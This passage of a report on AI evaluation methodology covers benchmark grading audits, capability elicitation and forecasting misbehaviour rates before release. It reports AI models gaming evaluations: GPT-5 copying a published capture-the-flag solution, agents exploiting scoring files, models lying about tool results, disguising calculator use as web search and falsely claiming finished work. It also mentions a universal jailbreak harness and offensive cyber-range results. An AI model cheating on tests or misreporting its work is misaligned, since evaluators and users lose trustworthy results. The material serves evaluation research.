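*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a careful audit of this one-sided kind. It covers 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. Two language models reviewed every transcript, including its screenshots. Two groups of people, working separately and without seeing the models' verdicts, reviewed 104 of the transcripts, including all those on which the models disagreed. Of the 150 recorded failures, 16 were really successes, 7 came from broken tasks and 5 remained unclear. The successes and broken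 tasks together put the share of wrong verdicts at 15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10–22%.

The causes varied by benchmark. Of 23 recorded failures on WebArena, 5 were correct outcomes that the benchmark's checks had rejected. AssistantBench had 5 broken tasks out of 23, from problems such as dead search engines and tests meant to keep bots out. On WorkArena, where programs check records in a business database, Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24. The pooled figure therefore depends on how many runs they took from each benchmark.

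Dong and colleagues note that their sample can't reveal false positives. The 15.3% is also a share of the recorded failures, not of the tasks the agents could do, so it doesn't estimate $\theta$. (In the invented table, 24% of the failures are wrong but $\theta$ is 39%.) To find the bias of these benchmarks, someone would have to audit a sample of the successes as well.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified selected its tasks even more strictly. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each with hidden tests that determine whether a fix passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation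 details that the description didn't specify. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. The remaining flawed tasks had miscellaneous problems. One task required a function called `get_annotation`, though its description never gave that name.

The 59.4% cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, because the audit sampled tasks that o3 kept failing, and flawed tests are one reason for those failures. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, so at least 16% are flawed if the engineers were right. The audit provides no evidence on the 362 tasks outside the sample. It was also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, since o3 would usually pass those tasks and they would not be sampled.

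False positives did arise in another way. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model used the software's release notes in its reasoning, which it had apparently seen in training, to guess a parameter that the description didn't require. Success on a task that is almost impossible to solve fairly is therefore a reason to look for leaked answers.

An evaluator can still examine some kinds of result more often than others, provided that every task has a known chance of selection. If task $i$ enters the audit with probability $r_i$, the weighted estimate is

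$$\widehat{\text{NDR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in s}\frac{o_i-e_i}{r_i}$$

This is valuable in tests of dangerous capabilities, where successes are rare. If a system passes 20 of 1,000 tasks, a simple random sample of 200 will contain about four successes. It is better to examine all 20, with $r_i=1$, and spend the rest of the effort on a random sample of the failures. An audit that selects results because they looked odd can't use this formula, because nobody knows how likely an ordinary-looking result was to be selected.

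### Faulty tasks and wrong scores

Several audits examine the tasks and graders instead of a system's results. *Veritas* (2026) did part of this work with an AI agent, which read a grading program's code and wrote candidate solutions that the program might grade incorrectly. *Veritas* counted a fault only if running the grader confirmed it.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
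| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference solution with one piece removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept a corrupted, defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 accept a corrupted, defective output |

DeepSWE here is a set of tasks, not the model DeepSWE-preview. These are shares of tasks with a known weakness, which can be much higher or lower than the share of wrong scores. A third of the DeepSWE tasks accept an incomplete fix, but this inflates a system's score only if the system submits fixes that are incomplete in the same way. The two MCP-Atlas faults also need different re-runs. Repeating the grading under the original conditions would expose a grader that gives different verdicts on the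 same text, but could easily miss one that rejects a correct paraphrase every time.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) distinguishes between the presence of a shortcut in a task and its effect on the evaluation. Of the 36 tasks in the AutoLab benchmark, 24 gave the agent access to a shortcut to a better score, often because files used for scoring were in the agent's workspace. The audit recorded that a shortcut had distorted the evaluation only if there was evidence that the agent had used it and received unearned credit. This distinction should be standard, because only findings of unearned credit belong in the NDR.

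The estimated number of broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro depends heavily on what counts as broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4%), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). A separate audit of the entire set, reported in the discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable.

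Much of the gap disappears once the definitions match. OpenAI also counted tests that are too lenient, which don't make a task unsolvable. The engineers identified this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Leaving these tasks out brings OpenAI's two figures to about 25% and 23%, close to the top of the other audit's range. "Unsolvable" is probably still too strong for some of the remaining tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of the benchmark, which would be impossible if a quarter of it had no passing solution. They may be guessing what the tests require, remembering the original fix or, as Cursor found, looking it up.

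OpenAI's figures could still be too low, because neither the agents nor the engineers examined the 445 tasks that the filter passed. Reviewing a random 50 of those would show how many faults the filter misses.

### Cyber, biology and chemistry tests

Audits of coding benchmarks greatly outnumber audits of tests for dangerous capabilities. The best-documented audit in cybersecurity is from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models. CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating. They contained far more text than its staff could read, so it had language models score each one against a rubric listing the known ways of cheating on that benchmark (CAISI, *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*).

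On 40 tasks from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, CAISI found four cases in which a model got its solution from the internet, three with OpenAI's GPT-5 and one with its o3. In one case GPT-5 downloaded a published account of the challenge and submitted the flag it contained. CAISI found no such cases among nine other models, but it ran the models different numbers of times, so the counts don't show which model is most likely to do this. Four cases would hardly change an average over many runs, but they matter more to someone who wants to know whether GPT-5 can solve one of those particular challenges.

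In biology, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* describes how an automated system called BenchGuard audited BIXBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. On a second scientific benchmark, giving BenchGuard the agents' full transcripts raised the share of known faults that one model found from 83.3% to 91.7%. On BIXBench, which offered only transcript summaries, the results were inconsistent. An outside auditor who receives only transcript summaries from a confidential biology test would have the same limitation. Tests of whether a model can help with chemical weapons seem to have no comparable public audit, so nobody outside the developers and a few government bodies can say how often their graders are wrong.

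### When the experts are wrong too

All the estimates above assume that the experts' outcome is correct. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows why this assumption is risky. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, had expert mathematicians re-review a random subsample of the problems, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. A month later, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set.

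The early review had two of the features recommended above, a random sample and expert reviewers, but still found only about an eighth as many errors. Part of the difference may come from a broader definition of an error. But a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and a reviewer who reads someone else's solution may miss a mistake that would be obvious after solving the problem from scratch. Similarly, three experts had screened every SWE-bench Verified task in 2024, before OpenAI found the 82 flawed ones.

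If the experts tend to make the same mistakes as the original procedure, the NDR will be too small. Suppose in the invented table the experts missed 10% of the tasks the system could do, and never passed a task it couldn't do. The true success rate would then be $0.44/0.9$, or about 49%, and the original score would be 19 points too low instead of 14. Reconciliation wouldn't reveal these errors, because the two runs agree on those tasks. So Salvucci and colleagues trust reconciled outcomes to show the direction and rough size of a bias, but not its exact size.

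Statisticians tested the assumption using the US Current Population Survey, which measures unemployment each month. The Census Bureau divided its reinterviews into two separate samples, an independent one to estimate response variance and a reconciled one, designed to produce the most accurate answers, to estimate bias. In *On the quality of reinterview data*, Biemer and Forsman (1992) derived inequalities that the two sets of results should satisfy if both procedures had worked as intended. The results were inconsistent, and Biemer and Forsman found convincing evidence that the errors were in the reconciled sample. According to Biemer and Bushery, the Census Bureau conducted reconciled reinterviews for this survey only before 1994.

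An AI evaluator can make a simple check of the same kind on grading. Suppose that a grader passes a certain transcript with probability $p$. Two independent gradings disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. If the correct verdict is a pass, the grader is wrong with probability $1-p$, and if it is a fail, with probability $p$. Both are at least $p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{share of wrong verdicts}\;\ge\;\frac{\text{GDR between independent gradings}}{2}$$

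If two independent gradings disagree on 12% of the transcripts, a good audit should find at least 6% of the original verdicts wrong. Auditors who overturn only 3% are missing at least half the errors, perhaps because they can see the original verdict and hesitate to contradict it.

Biemer and Woltman instead treat both measurements as fallible. Their latent class model gives each procedure a false negative rate and a false positive rate, and estimates all four. One two-by-two table doesn't contain enough information for this, but two tables do if they come from groups with different true success rates and the same error rates. In an AI evaluation, the groups might be a weak and a strong system. These assumptions are hard to meet. A strong system may have more of its unusual solutions rejected, which would make the error rates unequal. The model also requires the two procedures to make errors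 independently, and they won't if both use the same broken task.

Planting known errors is a more direct test. The evaluator adds 20 transcripts with deliberately wrong verdicts to the audit and counts how many the experts catch. If they catch 16, and also catch 80% of real errors of both kinds, an NDR of −14 points implies a bias of about −17.5 points. Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, in which case this correction would be too small.

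## How much expert elicitation changes a capability score

In the invented expert re-run, weak elicitation made the original score 6 points too low. Real gaps can be much larger. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with two scaffolds (it calls them harnesses). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC-AGI-3 tests general reasoning rather than dangerous capabilities, but the comparison is unusually clean because the model, the games and the tester stayed the same.

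The scaffolds differ in what information they keep. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets long, the Provider Adapter uses compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter version.

The two best scores came from different reasoning levels, but the gap appears at every level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", while its Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

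News coverage soon compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison. The newer model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so the other 37 points came from the change of harness.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and turning on compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

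### What an expert team changes

| Change | Why it can raise the score | Could an outside attacker do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and sampling settings | The model misreads fewer tasks and gives up less often | Yes |
| Tools and scaffold | The model can run code, check results and retry failed actions | Yes, often with an off-the-shelf agent |
| Context management | Earlier findings stay available during a long run | Yes |
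| Token budget | The model has room to explore and correct mistakes | Yes, if they can pay |
| More attempts, with feedback | One success is enough | Yes, if they can recognise success and survive failures |
| Version without refusals | The model attempts tasks that it would otherwise decline | With open or stolen weights, or a jailbreak that has much the same effect |
| Further training | The model practises the relevant skill or format | With the weights, or a fine-tuning service that allows it |

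Building a scaffold once required programming skill, but RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can now write and run the necessary scripts on demand. Experts can sometimes get past a model's refusals too. According to OpenAI, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that works across many requests, and then used OpenAI's Codex agent to build a harness that kept the pattern in place from turn to turn.

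These last two methods give evaluators an advantage over attackers only while the weights stay secure. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that fine-tuning needs examples, so it can't draw out a kind of attack that no human has discovered. Public measurements of how much fine-tuning alone adds to a dangerous-capability score seem hard to find, as do comparisons of weak and strong elicitation on biology tasks. Most of the evidence concerns scaffolds and token budgets in cybersecurity and software.

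### Better scaffolds, large gains and small ones

In Barnett and Thiergart's main example, from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on 5% of tasks in a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software weakness. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, it succeeded on 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several.

METR found a much smaller effect when it compared its own scaffolds with the commercial agents Claude Code and Codex. A participant in the discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* summarises the result as no significant difference. This doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million, regardless of scaffold, and warns that the commercial agents may need more. In several runs, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code spent most of an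 attempt on an automated script that never printed its results.

The two findings are compatible. A first scaffold that lacks something essential leaves a lot of room for improvement, whereas METR replaced one competent scaffold with another.

### Success against token budget

The most systematic measurements come from the AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, using one simple scaffold, large budgets and compaction. Each model made five runs per task without feedback and five more in which the software reported whether each submitted answer was correct. The table compares scores at the usual published budget (or the upper end of its range) with scores at the largest budget tested. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the average gain per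 tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M to 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16M to 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

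The ± figures probably describe variation between models. The FrontierMath gain amounts to one or two tasks, so it is a rough estimate.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising token budgets above typical levels does little to improve scores on the two software benchmarks. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro but misleading for TerminalBench, where the largest budget was only 1.4 times the usual one. Relative to the increase in budget, scores rose nearly as much on TerminalBench as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the token limit.

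Letting the model resubmit within the same run raised its success rate on all five benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On that exam, resubmission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it wasn't. Intruders often get this feedback, because they can see whether they got in.

The token budget most clearly affects scores on cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's earlier runs of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and every model's score was still rising at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number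 of points. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%. No model has completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no successes.

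In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the same range once in ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. At that rate, an attacker would need at most about a billion tokens per success on average.

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving, even when every model gets the same budget. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI deliberately limits its trend measurements to 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold, which understates what the models can do but lets AISI compare them over time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* later estimated that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' time horizon, measured at 80% success, from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest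 task in the suite takes 12 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

### When a low score is evidence of inability

A model's failure on a test is informative only if the test would probably have revealed the ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator thinks a model has a 50% chance of having some dangerous ability, and that a quick test would reveal it in 20% of the models that have it. Failing the quick test lowers that probability only to 44%. If a thorough test would reveal the ability in 95% of such models, failing it lowers the probability to about 5%. Evaluators rarely know these detection rates, so they look for indirect signs that their elicitation was good enough.

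One sign is a plateau. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model stops reaching harder tasks as its budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues measure the growth just before the limit. With $y(B)$ as the score at budget $B$, and $C$ as the largest budget tested, the rate of improvement is

$$g=\frac{y(C)-y(C/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

They call growth weak if $g$ is below 1 point per tenfold increase, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points from the last doubling.

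Small benchmarks can't measure a gain this small. Each FrontierMath curve is based on 60 runs, so a single late success adds 1.7 points. A "plateau" means that no run found its first solution in the second half of its budget. Even then, the true gain from doubling the budget could be as high as about 5 points at the 95% confidence level, or 16 points per tenfold increase.

Even a well-measured plateau shows only that the methods tried have stopped raising the score, and a different method may raise it further. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. But dividing the same total budget among ten separate attempts raised the average success rate from 50% to 78%, where success meant at least one response scoring above 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Longer runs had little chance to help because the software stopped a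 run after three equivalent answers in a row, and every HealthBench run without feedback ended that way.

Transcripts can show why runs failed. With feedback, about 39% of failed TerminalBench runs ended because they ran out of tokens, compared with 1% on SWE-Bench Pro, so a larger budget is more likely to help on TerminalBench. Mythos Preview failed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network. AISI rightly declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, and a newer version later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. However, reviewers can miss mistakes they don't know how to prevent, so a better scaffold might still help even when they find no mistakes in the transcripts.

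A wide margin below the danger threshold also helps, if it is larger than the gain from any elicitation the evaluator left out. Suppose, hypothetically, that the threshold is 50%, a model scores 20% with 10 million tokens, and each doubling of tokens adds 5 points. If the trend continued, the model would reach the threshold at 640 million tokens. That run would cost less than $800 at the top of AISI's reported cost range, so a 30-point margin would offer little protection against a determined attacker.

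METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk, and allowed for a margin by extrapolating the time-horizon trend aggressively over the next six months. Its conclusion also depended partly on the model's reasoning traces and on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation.

None of these signs shows what evaluators would find with a better method, which is why Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds.

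### Does heavy elicitation still measure the model?

Heavy elicitation partly measures the skill of the people doing it. If specialists spend weeks improving a scaffold, another team might get a much lower score from the same model, and ordinary users might never see the ability. ARC Prize also ran Astra in an advanced scaffold called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. Astra built planners, search programs and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had no such tools.

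Elicitation can also inflate a score. If experts tune a prompt on the same tasks they use for scoring, the prompt may work well only on those tasks. The AI Security Institute therefore keeps separate tasks for elicitation and testing. Generous scoring rules also inflate scores. McFadyen and colleagues gave a run credit if any of its submissions was correct, although someone without an answer key would have to choose among them. They found that counting only the first or last submission lowered solve rates on most benchmarks.

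The usual reply is that a misuse evaluation should test whatever system an attacker could build, even if no company sells it. A plain scaffold may also differ from any deployed product. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex both retain reasoning and use compaction, so the harness that gave GPT-5.6 Sol its low scores lacked features of those products. OpenAI has an interest in settings that suit its own models, but the same point applies to any product that works this way. McFadyen and colleagues also used only general methods and applied them in the same way to every model, so their gains don't depend on clever tuning for particular benchmarks.

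The objection that scores depend on the evaluators' skill is harder to dismiss. Two teams could elicit the same model separately, then test their methods on tasks that neither had seen. The difference between their scores would roughly show how much the result depends on the team, though both might miss the same technique. Experts should also decide what general help to give the model before they see the test tasks. If they put the key step of a solution in the prompt, the score reflects their own ability instead of the model's.

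The appropriate amount of elicitation depends on the claim. OpenAI recommends the strongest credible setup for claims about capability, and equal budgets with shared harnesses for comparisons between models. For tests of safeguards, it recommends matching the attacker's resources, because too large a budget could exaggerate the risk. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, and AISI uses small budgets for trends and large ones for its ranges. Heavy elicitation is justified when a score will decide whether a model needs protections, because missing an ability that attackers can find is usually the worse mistake, but the resulting score is the wrong basis for a claim about what ordinary users will encounter.

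### Recording the effort

A later team can't match the first team's elicitation if all it has is the name of a scaffold and a token limit. Even "5 million tokens" is ambiguous. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens equally. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which also sets budgets in tokens, counts an output token as two uncached input tokens and a cached input token as one-tenth of an uncached one. An agent rereads its history at every step, so the two totals can differ widely. Suppose a run uses 9.5 million cached input tokens, 0.5 million uncached input tokens and 0.2 million output tokens. The total is 10.2 million under McFadyen and colleagues' method and 1.85 million under the method in *Agent in a Bottle*. The first team should therefore record the raw count of each token type, the cost and the time taken.

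An evaluation report should also say whether the agent knew its budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tests security agents under cost limits without telling them the limit, so the evaluator can use one long run to estimate the success rate at every smaller budget. In *Agent in a Bottle*, the agents could check their remaining tokens at any time. An agent that knows it has 5 million tokens may pace itself differently from one with 1 million, so cutting off the longer transcript at 1 million tokens doesn't show what the agent would have done with the smaller budget.

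Evaluators should report context management just as precisely. *Beyond Success Rate* compacted the history when it filled 90% of the model's context window (the text it can read at once), while McFadyen and colleagues did so at 130,000 tokens for every model. For repeated attempts, the record should include the number of runs, the feedback, and the rules for stopping and for choosing a final answer. It also helps to calculate Irregular's cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, at several budgets. This measure usually falls and then rises as the budget grows, so evaluators can see when extra tokens start to make each success more expensive.

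The human effort spent on elicitation is easy to overlook. AISI's testing tiers range from automated runs lasting a few days to expert work lasting several weeks, with bespoke elicitation starting in the middle tier. A useful record would give the hours spent, the staff's expertise, the number of prompts and scaffolds they tried, the tasks they tuned on, and the ideas that failed, which a second team might otherwise spend its first week repeating.

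The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, says that replication may need everything from the exact prompts to the scoring rubrics, but that some techniques may be too sensitive to share. In that case, the first team could at least publish the budget, the hours and the score curve, and give the code to the second team in confidence.

The second team should first reproduce the original score with the original settings. It can then improve one thing at a time, without reducing any other resource. If it changes everything at once and the score rises, it will have a better lower bound on the model's ability but won't know what the first team missed.

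## Re-running evaluations under deployment conditions

A deployment-conditions re-run estimates how often something happens when people use the product. For the flag-hunting agent, the question is no longer whether it can break into a network, but in how many of 100,000 ordinary sessions it enters a system without permission. The answer depends on the users as well as the agent. If requests of type $x$ make up a share $w_x$ of all use, and the system misbehaves on a share $p_x$ of them, the rate in use is

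$$r=\sum_x w_x\,p_x$$

A capability test is meant to find any type of request with a high $p_x$. The rate in use can be tiny even when one $p_x$ is close to 1, if very few people make that type of request.

### The product instead of the model

Running an evaluation with the product's safeguards and system prompt in place can change how models compare as well as their scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes office tasks designed to lead agents into harmful mistakes, such as unauthorised payments. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without its confirmation policy, which instructs a deployed agent when to ask for the user's approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Sol's rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. Even the rates with the policy don't estimate how often bad outcomes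 occur in ordinary use, because OpenAI wrote the tasks to be adversarial.

Routing between models is also part of the product. If a filter sends a request to an older model, as Anthropic's can, a re-run under deployment conditions should grade the older model's answer, because that is what the user receives.

An evaluation can use realistic inputs and still leave out parts of the deployed system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates from real conversations that about 0.056% of the model's replies would violate the harassment policy. That figure covers the model without the other layers of protection, so OpenAI expects a lower rate in production. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per reply or per conversation. If 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful and harmful replies are independent, about 1 in 500 conversations with 20 replies will contain a harmful reply.

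### Replaying old conversations with a new model

After release, an evaluator with access can grade a sample of live traffic. Before release, no such traffic exists, so OpenAI developed a method called Deployment Simulation, which it published in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method's steps.

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old reply.
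2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for every category, old and new, and measure how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and roughly 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The study included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files.

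Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, help with violence, and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include inventing facts, lying about tool results, and stating in the reasoning that the conversation is a test. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One predicts that each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine of the content categories.

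Over three launches, the rate in one of those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%) and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). For the GPT-5.4 launch alone, they predicted 4 of 4 and 2 of 4, respectively. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Excluding extremism, Deployment Simulation predicted 9 of 10 changes and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 of 10, a much smaller advantage.

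Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The usual measure is the ratio error between the forecast $f$ and the observed rate $o$:

$$E=\max\!\left(\frac{f}{o},\,\frac{o}{f}\right)$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median ratio error of 1.5. If the observed rate is 10, a forecast of 5 or 20 has a ratio error of 2. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

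| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
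| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate was well below the previous model's, but the behaviour became three times as common.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption of no change, but the data didn't support it (p = 0.66). The forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but some of the misses were large. Leaving out calculator hacking wouldn't reverse the overall result.

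The team points out that the forecasts beat an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is weaker support than it seems, because that assumption is bound to do badly in categories selected for having changed, and nobody can make that selection before release. The forecasts also beat Challenging Prompts on rates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't count this result as confirmatory because it had corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes.

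To find the source of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Let $a$ be GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rate when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast), $b$ its rate when it replays its own, and $o$ its rate in production. Then

$$\frac{a}{o}=\frac{a}{b}\times\frac{b}{o}$$

The factor $a/b$ reflects the change in what people were asking, while $b/o$ reflects differences between the replay software and the real product. Those differences caused most of the largest errors. If the replay software had matched the product perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. The team suspects the problem was that the software generated replies differently from the live service. It has since fixed the software, which is encouraging, but the repaired version still needs to be tested on a new launch.

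### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators rarely have access to production traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations. The same model grader scored the replies in 19 categories, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the rates with estimates from at least roughly 200,000 production conversations per model.

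About 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. Because the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, estimates with even this wide a margin could still separate common failures from rare ones. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered three of the models, the average ratio error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

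The estimates were much worse for behaviour involving tools and long tasks. In six such categories, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work, the ratio errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat contains little of this kind of use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

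Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside team can therefore use WildChat to screen a chatbot for common failures and get a rough idea of which are most frequent, but shouldn't use it to estimate how often an agent misuses its tools.

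Public data also allows comparisons between companies, since everyone can replay the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of them to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check the responses for misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models also tested with Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, the two rankings were nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI models. They repeated the grading with o3 and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. There is also no production data from the other developers to check the rates against.

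### Counting rare events

Random sampling spends most of its effort on harmless conversations. As in an audit of rare successes, an evaluator can instead take extra conversations from risky groups and weight the results. If group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of traffic, and the evaluator finds $k_h$ events in $n_h$ replies, the weighted rate is

$$\hat r=\sum_h W_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

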